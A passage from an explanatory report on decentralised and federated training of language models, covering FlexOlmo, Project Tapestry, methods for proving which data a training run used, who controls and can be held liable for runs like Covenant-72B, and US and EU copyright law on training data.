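| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

The model trained with the datasets kept apart scored 3.7 points lower than one trained jointly on all of them, though the joint model used twice the compute. The largest version of FlexOlmo had seven private experts and 37 billion weights. The paper reports that it improved on the public model by an average of 41%, but the average scores in the paper rise from 42.4 to 52.4, an increase of about 24%.

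No real data owners took part in the experiment. Ai2's researchers assembled the seven "private" datasets themselves, including news articles from DCLM and Reddit posts that another project had released. Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023, but the researchers could still use the released copies. The experiment therefore shows only that the method works technically.

An owner can withdraw by having their expert and its router entry deleted. No other part of the model learned from that owner's data, so nothing needs retraining. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. beSpacific's *A New Kind of AI Model Lets Data Owners Take Control*, a repost of a WIRED article, suggests that a magazine publisher could contribute its archive and withdraw it during a legal dispute.

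Ai2 (2025) describes this as keeping owners in control even after deployment. That is true if one organisation hosts the model and honours requests to delete an expert, but if the weights are published, anyone who has downloaded the expert can keep using it. Deleting an expert also leaves the public model unchanged, including anything it learned from copies of the owner's work on the web.

Sharing an expert also reveals a little of the data it was trained on. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues took 10,000 documents from their mathematics dataset, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and had it continue the text ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from an ordinary model trained on the mathematics data, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo. The rate was 0.1% for a model that had not been trained on the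 data, because some openings have an obvious continuation. For sensitive data, they recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the weights can reveal about any one document.

### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants to use a form of federated learning on a much larger scale. Its *Project Tapestry* (2026) sets out a plan for institutions and countries to train a shared model while keeping sensitive data local. Each partner may then build its own version of the model. On 1 September 2026, the project reported its first results, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States that exchanged only weights.

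In the trial, when the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had faster machines than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. The project hopes to finish training a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It will attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it finds enough money, data and computing power.

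Tapestry asks contributors to describe where their data came from, who owns it, what its licence permits and whether it contains personal information. This is far more than Teutonic-I required. But the data stays with the contributor, so the other partners have to trust the description. The partners are still turning a first draft of the data rules into something members can sign. According to AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Wampler said one of the hard problems is preventing the shared model from memorising private data.

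### Proving which data a run used

A developer or peer can lie about its data, so researchers have looked for ways to check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls such a method a proof of training data. Its version requires the developer to give an auditor the data in the order it was used, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run.

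The auditor can check the checkpoints against the data because a model briefly remembers what it has just read:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this passage

Memorisation of a passage is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on that passage, so losses of 3.0 and 2.8 give a memorisation of 0.2. It tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, and then fades. If the developer claims to have used a passage between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, memorisation should peak at the fifth. Developers must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a matching dataset afterwards. The auditor can also repeat a few suspicious stretches of training and compare the weights.

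Without the repeated training, these checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original run. Choi and colleagues tried them on a model with 124 million weights, after secretly adding text to one stretch of the run. The memorisation test missed the addition because an auditor cannot test for undisclosed passages. An unusually large change in the weights revealed it, and repeating that stretch confirmed it. But smaller additions could go undetected, and Choi and colleagues concede that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The auditor also has to see confidential data and own hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

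A dishonest developer might invent the checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having the hardware log snapshots of the weights during training. The developer would then have to produce a training history that leads to each logged snapshot. The proposal concerns data centres, where an inspector knows which chips to examine. For Covenant-72B, the logging would have had to work on servers belonging to dozens of strangers.

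*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical recent method. A program running beside the training software records a hash of each batch of data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to check whether the recorded data produces the recorded change in the weights. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. An auditor needs only the weights to check a claim that the developer did not use a particular text, but also needs the training data to check a claim that the developer did use it.

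Random checks work better against large additions than small ones. If a developer uses undeclared text in k steps, the chance that none of them is among the repeated steps is 0.99ᵏ. By the earlier estimate of 27 billion tokens for Books3, its books average about 137,000 tokens each. One training step by a Covenant-72B peer covered about 393,000 tokens, so a book would fill a third of a step:

one book, in one step: 0.99¹ = 99% chance of escaping

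1,000 books, in about 348 steps: 0.99³⁴⁸ ≈ 3% chance of escaping

The method could therefore expose the use of a publisher's whole catalogue but would probably miss a single title. Repeating more steps would improve the odds but take more computation.

Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer cannot forge or alter the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machine. They disguise its code to make tampering difficult. A stronger alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proofs of a complete training run too computationally demanding for large language models. They instead certify how the finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. These proofs take 131 seconds for the operations they cover in a 13-billion-weight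 model, but they do not identify its training data.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) suggests attested hardware as a complement when such proofs take too much computation. This hardware runs a program in a protected area of a chip and signs a statement of what it ran. An auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that the machine's owner cannot break the protection.

A decentralised run would need such evidence from every peer, and the peers would have to follow a declared procedure, whereas Gauntlet is designed to let them vary theirs. Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would prove only that a developer trained on certain data, such as a pirated book, and not that anyone had permission to use it.

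### A publisher asks whether its books were used

A publisher that wants to know whether Covenant-72B learned from its books can start with the model card, where Lidin and colleagues name DCLM as the dataset. DCLM is public, so the publisher can search it for passages. However, it contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, and the run used less than a third of them. The publisher would need the organisers' list of shards to find out whether they distributed a particular passage. Even if the passage isn't in those shards, a peer could have added it privately.

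The organisers of Teutonic-I can't tell a publisher whether its books were used in training. The publisher would have to find the people behind up to 191 winning entries, some of whom used pseudonyms, and hope they had kept records and would tell the truth. Otherwise, it would have to look for traces of its books in the finished weights.

With a model like FlexOlmo, a publisher that contributed an expert knows which books it used and can ask the host to remove them. A publisher that never joined is in a weaker position, because another participant might have trained an expert on pirated copies of its books and given the coordinator only the weights. Tapestry would also have required that participant to describe the data and its licence, so even if the description were false, the publisher would have a named institution to question.

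## Who can be held responsible for a decentralised run

The fourth premise of the escape argument is that no one within a court's reach is responsible for a decentralised run. This combines a practical claim, that no one can stop the run, with a legal claim, that no one is liable for it. A storage company may be able to halt a run without breaking any law itself, and a developer may be liable for software that no one can switch off any more.

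### The control points of Covenant-72B

A control point is a person, company or service whose refusal would stop or change a training run. Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, but Lidin and colleagues' account indicates at least seven control points.

| Control point | What its refusal would stop | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI, which led the run | Changes to the software, settings and schedule | Another team, starting from a saved copy of the model |
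| The validator | The choice of updates, and so each round's new model | Another validator that the peers accept |
| The Bittensor blockchain | Registration and payment of peers | Another network whose tokens the peers want |
| Cloudflare | The exchange of updates | Another storage company |
| The host of the data shards | The supply of new text | Another host, since most of the text is public |
| Hugging Face | Downloads of the model from its main site | Other sites, or torrents |
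| Owners of the GPUs | One peer's contribution | Spare peers |

Some of these refusals would have caused only a delay. Peers downloaded their shards ahead of time, so they could have kept training for a while after the host removed the rest. The run could probably have moved from Cloudflare to a rival that sells the same kind of storage. Covenant AI and the validator would have been harder to replace, because the peers would have had to agree on who took over.

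Control points can also help a court identify people. Every peer had to store its updates in its own Cloudflare account and give the other participants the location and credentials needed to access them. A court could order Cloudflare to disclose who had opened those accounts. Many peers probably also rented their servers from another company, which would have their payment details.

### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

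A dispute soon after the run gives some idea of who held power over it. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Upgrades to Bittensor go through an account that three people manage jointly. Dare said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked.

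Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending emissions (the new tokens that fund each project), taking away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels, retiring its infrastructure without agreement and timing large token sales to pressure the team. The price of Bittensor's token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day. He said that he could not suspend emissions and had no more privileges than any other token holder. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three projects because the projects were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in them. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism.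 He said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person account.

Nobody has settled which of them is right about that account. But Steeves acknowledged that his sales had affected emissions, as all purchases and sales on Bittensor do, so a big investor can reduce a project's income by selling. Covenant AI could also abandon its projects at any time. Lidin and colleagues list Steeves as a co-author of the paper that introduced Gauntlet, so he helped to design both the scoring system and the network it ran on. A court seeking someone to question about Covenant-72B could start with the two men, who had argued publicly under their own names about who controlled the network.

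### Liability for other people's copying

If training on copyrighted works is unlawful, whoever makes the copies is directly liable, even without meaning to infringe. The organisers of Covenant-72B prepared and distributed the dataset, so they made copies themselves. A rights holder could sue them for those copies without showing that they were responsible for anyone else's copying.

Secondary liability, or liability for somebody else's infringement, matters more in a project such as Teutonic-I, where participants chose their own data. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes how American courts developed it in disputes over file-sharing. Napster, the first big music-sharing service, stored no songs, but its servers indexed the songs on its users' computers. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, because it knew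 about infringing files and could have removed them from the index and barred the people sharing them. Napster could not comply with the resulting order and shut down.

Grokster and StreamCast then released file-sharing programs without a central index. Once people had the software, neither company could control what they did with it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that anyone who distributes a tool "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. The companies had tried to attract former Napster users, had not tried to filter out pirated files, and earned more from advertising as people used the software more. The court added that a lack of filters would not have been enough without other evidence of intent. Grokster closed later that year under a settlement.

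Decentralising the index did not protect these companies, because the case depended on what they had tried to achieve. The same reasoning would apply to the people behind a training network if they advertised it as the place to train on pirated books.

The Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability in *Cox v. Sony*, which it decided on 25 March 2026. Sony and other record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music over BitTorrent. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 customers for repeated infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. As Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, explains, a provider now counts as a contributory infringer only if it intended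 its service to be used for infringement. There are two ways to show this:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement.
- **Tailoring:** the service has no substantial lawful use.

Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough to make a company liable. A company that rents out servers or publishes general training software is therefore fairly safe from this kind of claim, even if it suspects that some users train on pirated books. Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but thought the majority had closed off other kinds of liability for no good reason.

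The ruling did not address vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Ochoa expects copyright owners to try this claim next. It may be stronger against decentralised training than it was against Cox, because a validator decides whose work to accept in every round, which in Covenant-72B is about every 20 minutes. Direct profit would be harder to prove. A lower court had already rejected the direct-profit part of the claim against Cox, because customers paid the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. A publisher suing a token project would probably have to show that pirated books made the model or its token more valuable.

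Storage companies are also more exposed to liability than Cox was, because they keep the files on their own machines. US law protects them if they remove infringing material when a rights holder complains, and Ochoa thinks most will continue to do so. Such a complaint could work against shards that contain a book's text, but would be poorly suited to a peer's updates, which are lists of changes to the weights.

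EU law can reach further. In *Stichting Brein v Ziggo* (2017), a Dutch anti-piracy group wanted two internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a site that indexed torrents but hosted none of the films or music itself. The EU's Court of Justice held that the site's operators were communicating the works to the public, which requires permission. They had sorted the torrents into categories, deleted faulty ones and knew that many of the works were pirated. In 2021 the court added that a platform can be liable if it knows in general terms that users upload pirated files and does not take the precautions expected of a diligent operator, though the uploads alone do not make it liable. A platform in the EU might therefore be liable for knowing about infringement and failing to stop it, which is not enough to make a provider a contributory infringer under *Cox*.

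### When token holders count as partners

A network with no company behind it may still count as an organisation in law. Many blockchain projects call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote on decisions with tokens. American courts have had to decide whether a DAO is just software or a group of people who can be sued.

Ooki DAO ran a trading platform that its founders had previously operated through a company. According to the CFTC (2023), the US regulator that sued the DAO, they set it up to avoid legal accountability. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and the judge let the regulator serve its papers by posting them in the DAO's online forum. In June 2023 he held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and so a "person" that could break the law. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading, and ordered its web host and domain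 registrar to take down its site. Baker McKenzie's *Court holds DAO may be sued as person and orders the shutdown* (2023) notes that taking down the site may have been the only way to give the ban any effect. The regulator also held the founders, as members of the DAO, liable for its debts. The judgment is a weak precedent because the judge heard only one side.

The defendants in the case against Lido DAO contested it. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards and keeps a share of them. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on its tokens, sued the DAO and several of its investors for selling unregistered securities. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in court to argue that Lido was only software. In November 2024, a federal judge in California rejected that argument, finding that Samuels had described "an entity run by people", with some 70 employees, according to Goldman's *Decentralized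 Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*. Under California law, people who run a business together for profit form a partnership whether they mean to or not, and partners can be personally liable for its debts. The judge let the claim proceed against three large investors that had allegedly helped to run Lido, and dismissed it against a fourth.

Miles Jennings, a lawyer at the crypto arm of one of those three investors, warned that even posting in a DAO's forum might now make someone liable, according to The Defiant's *California rules governance participants are liable for Lido DAO's actions*. But the judge had decided only that Samuels' allegations were enough for the case to continue, DL News reports. The latest step listed in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is a law firm's request in January 2025 to help lead the case, so who counts as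 a partner is still undecided. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, report that a third court, in a case over $1.7 million lost to a phishing attack, thought every token holder might plausibly be a partner. They advise DAOs to form a proper legal entity. Their law firm also sells insurance against this risk.

None of these cases involved copyright, but a publisher could use the same reasoning against a training network whose token holders vote on its rules and share its income. The reasoning might work less well against ordinary holders of Bittensor's token. If Dare is right that Steeves effectively controls the upgrades, the other holders look more like customers than partners, and a claimant would have more reason to sue Steeves than the other holders.

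### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the nearest precedent for software that nobody can switch off. It mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't trace a withdrawal to a deposit. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the central part of the code, which has since run on the Ethereum blockchain without an operator. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), investigators had linked it to more than $7 billion in laundered currency, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

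In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed sanctions on property, and the court held that code that nobody can own, alter or withhold from others is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Tornado Cash's developers have fared worse than its code. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judge called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals "by its nature and design", according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Pertsev was reportedly appealing. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* explains that the jury could not agree on the more serious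 charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. She had not yet decided when she moved his retrial on the unresolved charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The third founder, Roman Semenov, also faces US charges.

Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox* in his defence. Prosecutors replied that the cases have nothing in common, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). They say Storm told theft victims that he had little control over Tornado Cash, while he and his partners made more than 250 changes to the infrastructure around it. They argue that he still had plenty of control after the core code could no longer be changed.

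A model whose pieces stay spread across a network, as in Long's "No-Off Problem", might resemble that core code. A court could not usefully order the network to stop, but it could still punish the people who built it, if they had broken the law, or those who kept maintaining the parts needed to use it.

### Whether this discourages lawful software

Many developers think such cases will deter people from useful work. The Rage reports that Storm's lawyers argue software is speech and remains legally protected even though it also performs a function. A researcher who publishes a better way to compress updates doesn't know who will use it, and could decide not to publish if she risked prison or unlimited debts. Goldman similarly argues that investors would hesitate to buy tokens that might make them liable for an organisation's past debts.

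Congress has considered a partial remedy. Under a provision of the CLARITY Act, developers who don't control customers' funds would not count as money transmitters, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *The CLARITY Act Protects Software Developers While Promoting Responsible DeFi Innovation*. Coin Center, which lobbies for cryptocurrency users, calls the provision essential in *The BRCA survived Clarity's markup. Do not give it up now*. Groups representing sheriffs, police chiefs and prosecutors objected that it would leave gaps in the rules against money laundering, according to Sandmark's *CLARITY Act Reignites Debate over Crypto Developer Liability* (2026). The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate by 49 to 50 in September 2026, and EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that it was still pending in late October. The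 provision would not affect copyright claims.

A senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that writing code is not a crime, but that the department would still prosecute people who knowingly help criminals. In Storm's case, prosecutors argue that he could have built a service able to identify its users and block transactions. They say that if leaving out these features were a defence, anyone could escape the rules for banks the same way.

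Both sides have a point, but their disagreement matters less for training methods than for mixers. DiLoCo has nothing to do with piracy, and large companies can use it in their own data centres. After *Cox*, publishing such a method carries little risk under US copyright law. People who run a training project are in a different position, because they can set rules about data and exclude peers who ignore them. The prosecutors' argument is more worrying for someone who designs a network without such controls on principle. *Grokster* gives that person some protection in a US copyright case, since a missing filter does not prove intent without other evidence, but European law gives them less.

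### Three imagined runs

**A start-up with approved peers.** Suppose a company trains a model on machines belonging to 20 partners it has vetted, much as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1. A publisher whose books were in the dataset would sue the company, which chose and distributed the text. The publisher could identify the partners from the company's records and add them as defendants, because they made copies too. The company's investors would not normally be liable for its debts. A single order to the company could end the run, so the fourth premise is false here.

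**A token network with known founders.** Suppose the run works like Covenant-72B, with open entry and payment in tokens. The team that assembled the dataset is still the easiest target. If the peers chose their own data, the publisher would have to argue that the team encouraged piracy, or could have excluded the offenders and profited from keeping them. The publisher could make the same arguments against whoever ran the validator. The founders of the underlying blockchain would have a better defence, because many unrelated projects use it. Large token holders might be liable as partners if they helped to run the project, though no court has settled that. Peers would be liable for their own copying. Storage companies, server rental companies and the exchanges where peers sell their tokens could help identify them. Some peers would be abroad or not worth suing, but the publisher wouldn't need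 to sue them all, because a court order against the team and the validator's operator would probably halt the run.

The organisers might instead be **a pseudonymous group with no company and no hosted services**, whose peers exchange everything directly. The publisher might win a default judgment, as the regulator did against Ooki DAO, but there would be no web host or registrar to carry it out. The fourth premise could hold for such a group, at least for a while.

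Open entry would still help a claimant, because an investigator could join as a peer and record the other peers' internet addresses. The record companies' agent identified Cox's customers in much the same way. A pseudonymous leader also remains a control point, and an order would work once someone identified that person.

The group would probably have less money to work with, though it could issue a token. Lido raised its first capital by selling tokens to venture investors, and Bitcoin shows that a pseudonymous founder can attract billions of dollars' worth of equipment that way. But any computer can check a Bitcoin miner's work almost instantly, whereas someone has to judge whether a peer's update has improved the model. Contributors would have to trust an unknown person to score them fairly and not disappear with the proceeds.

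Hardware would be a bigger problem for peers who insisted on anonymity. Servers powerful enough to help train Covenant-72B are too expensive for most people to buy, and renting one usually means identifying yourself to the provider, so these peers would mostly have to use machines they already owned. Home computers can train a model together if they split it by layers, but the models trained this way so far have had about 8 billion weights, and a company organised the training.

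Doing without hosted storage would also slow the run down. In Covenant-72B, each peer uploaded its 2-gigabyte update once and Cloudflare delivered it to everyone else. With 20 peers and no storage company, the peers would have to supply all 19 copies of every update themselves. At the upload speed of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give:

19 × 2 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ (110 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 2,760 seconds, or 46 minutes

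Each round of training lasted only 20 minutes, so the GPUs would be idle about 70% of the time. If each of a peer's eight GPUs had its own link of that speed, the exchange would take about six minutes. Peers could also send less data by adding updates together along the way, but then nobody could check each update separately for sabotage.

All of this would make the model smaller or worse. The group would also find it harder to correct mistakes during the run, because people who don't know one another would have to agree on every change. Covenant AI's staff made such corrections when progress stalled in their run. The group would get a better model by fine-tuning one that a company had already published. One member with a suitable server could do that alone, and a claimant would then have to find only that person.

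## Copyright in a training run spread over many countries

Finding the people behind a training run helps a publisher only if they broke a law that applied to them. The fifth premise of the escape argument is that no country's law clearly covers the copying once the dataset, the machines and the finished model are in different places. Copyright is national, so courts generally judge each copy by the law of the country where it was made. During a training run, different people make many copies of every book used.

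### What happens to one book

If the dataset for a run organised like Covenant-72B includes a novel, a court could treat at least six of the things that happen to the novel as copying or distribution.

| What happens | Who does it | What they copy or share |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the text | Whoever compiles the dataset, then the organisers | The whole novel |
| Seeding it | Anyone whose torrent or IPFS software uploads it to others | Pieces of the novel |
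| Hosting tokenised shards | The organisers, on a storage company's machines | The whole novel, as numbers |
| Holding a shard | Each peer that downloads it | The novel, or passages from it |
| Training | The same peers | Passages, briefly, in the chips' memory |
| Publishing the weights | The organisers and the model's host, then everyone who downloads it | Whatever the model memorised |

The first copy of the training text often predates the training run. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, made the copies that researchers later filtered to create DCLM, the main dataset for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B's organisers copied the text again when they downloaded DCLM, and a court can judge that copy separately.

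Converting the novel to tokens makes little legal difference. Each token number stands for a fixed piece of text, so anyone with the same conversion table can turn a shard back into the novel. Judge Alsup included the tokenised versions in his list of the copies at issue in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The legal blog IP Update notes that his list also included the trained models, which the plaintiffs said kept "compressed" copies of their books.

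Dividing the novel among peers doesn't help much either. An average book in Books3 has about 137,000 tokens, or 67 passages of the length used in Covenant-72B. If the organisers shuffle the passages, perhaps no peer will ever hold the whole book. But each passage is about 1,500 words long, and courts have protected much shorter extracts. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that even 11 words can be protected if they express the author's own creativity. In 1985, the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs.

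Seeding a file is riskier than holding a copy, because it passes the work to other people. In *Mircom v Telenet* (2021), the Court of Justice held that people who upload pieces of a file over BitTorrent are making the work available to the public, even if no single piece is usable on its own. The same reasoning would probably apply to IPFS users, whose software also shares downloads by default.

The updates that peers exchange probably carry the least copyright risk of any part of the process, because a claimant would struggle to show that an update contains a copy of a protected work, such as a novel.

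### Fair use in American courts

In the United States, most of these copies are lawful only if they count as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

Two judges in the same California court applied this test to language models in June 2025. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* in the first case, Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was keeping a digital library of the purchased ones, but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was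 not.

Alsup accepted the scanning partly because each scan replaced a printed copy and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared the scans outside the company. The organisers of a decentralised run could also buy and scan books, but they would find it hard to make the same argument because they would have to send the text to strangers. Pinning a dataset for years after the run also looks more like keeping a permanent library than like training.

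Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was wilful:

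minimum: 482,000 × $750 ≈ $360 million

maximum: 482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

Anthropic therefore paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any models. The settlement covers only past conduct. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training and does not cover claims about what Claude writes.

A decentralised group that built its dataset from pirate libraries could face the same claim, even if higher courts decide that training itself is always fair use. But few such groups could pay $3,000 a book.

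In the second case, 13 authors sued Meta. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains that Meta had tried to license books, found this harder than it expected and downloaded them from shadow libraries instead. Judge Vince Chhabria called the training "highly transformative", because people read books for entertainment and education, while Meta used them to build a tool that can write many kinds of text. He found it reasonable to copy whole books, because models work better with more good material, and gave little weight to the piracy.

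But Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence on the fourth factor. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of those books copied theirs. Alsup had rejected this theory. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes Chhabria's opinion as a roadmap for other authors to make this argument. A model with freely downloadable weights could cause this harm as easily as a commercial one, so giving it away would not necessarily protect its makers.

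### The dispute over torrents

Chhabria's ruling on training left open whether Meta had also distributed the books. Meta had downloaded them over BitTorrent, so it may have passed pieces of them to other users. According to his order, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey, Meta disagree on how to proceed* (2025), this alleged distribution "must be addressed independently".

Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta argues any uploading was an inherent part of a fair use. Meta says that torrents were the only way to get the Anna's Archive collection in bulk and that BitTorrent users upload to one another by design. Three other claimants with related cases against Meta reply that uploading is a setting users can change. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop the company's machines from uploading finished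 files, though apparently not files still downloading.

The authors suing Meta asked for records of how OpenAI and Anthropic had configured their own torrent software. In September 2026, a magistrate judge refused because an expert could test the software that Meta used, but he ordered Meta to hand over logs of every command typed on the servers it had used for torrents. The AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the authors' main brief as due on 11 December 2026 and a hearing on 25 February 2027.

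This dispute matters more to decentralised projects than to Meta. A company can download a dataset once, switch off uploading and train in private. A project that distributes its dataset over BitTorrent or IPFS needs its peers to upload, since otherwise everybody depends on the few machines that started with a copy. If Meta's defence fails, any peer in the United States that helped spread pirated books could be liable, even if the claims about training fail. A project can avoid this problem by having peers download shards from ordinary cloud storage, as Covenant-72B did, but a court can then order the host to remove them.

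### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* and the cases still to come

A federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS, a start-up, built a search engine for legal research. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The contractor's staff took many of the questions from headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its own search service, Westlaw. The court found that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that copying them was not fair use.

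ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy for free. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why this argument failed. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court considered ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions, but used the headnotes because that was easier. It had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but each was a complete work. ROSS also intended its product to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had already switched.

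The ruling does not settle the question for language models, because ROSS's system did not generate text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed this point, but lawyers expect claimants in other AI cases to cite the court's reasoning. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision, particularly on merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote restates a rule of law, which limits the ways to word it.

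A decentralised group that trained a legal assistant on a publisher's summaries would be in much the same position as ROSS. The group might argue that contributors had prepared the data, but this would be untested because ROSS accepted responsibility for its contractor's copying. A general model trained on novels has a better defence because it does many things that a novel does not.

The next major decision may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of lawsuits by newspapers and authors against OpenAI. The New York Times, which sued in 2023, says OpenAI's models can reproduce passages from its articles almost word for word. OpenAI has asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in a brief (2026) that training is not transformative, that a market for training licences already exists, and that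 the knowing use of pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. CCIA, an industry group, takes the opposite side in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) and calls the litigation the most important opportunity so far to resolve the question.

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works. In June, the authors who lost to Meta asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. They cited the conflicting rulings as a reason to let a higher court decide.

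### Text and data mining in Europe

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing digital material automatically to find patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has reserved the right. Both require lawful access to the work, which a pirate site does not provide.

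Owners of material on the open web have to opt out in a way that machines can read. A common method is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should leave alone. But *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* points out that the directive gives little guidance on what counts as an effective opt-out. A publisher can put such a file on its own site, but not on another site that has copied its books.

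It is also unclear whether the exception covers training a model that writes text. *Generative AI and intellectual property* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) found that most legal writing assumes it does. The paper also cites a study for the European Parliament, which concluded that lawmakers had not designed the exception for this kind of training. In *Like Company v Google*, a news publisher sued after Google's chatbot summarised one of its articles. In April 2025, the Hungarian court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice whether training a chatbot copies the texts it learns from and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. An answer would bind the courts of all 27 member states.

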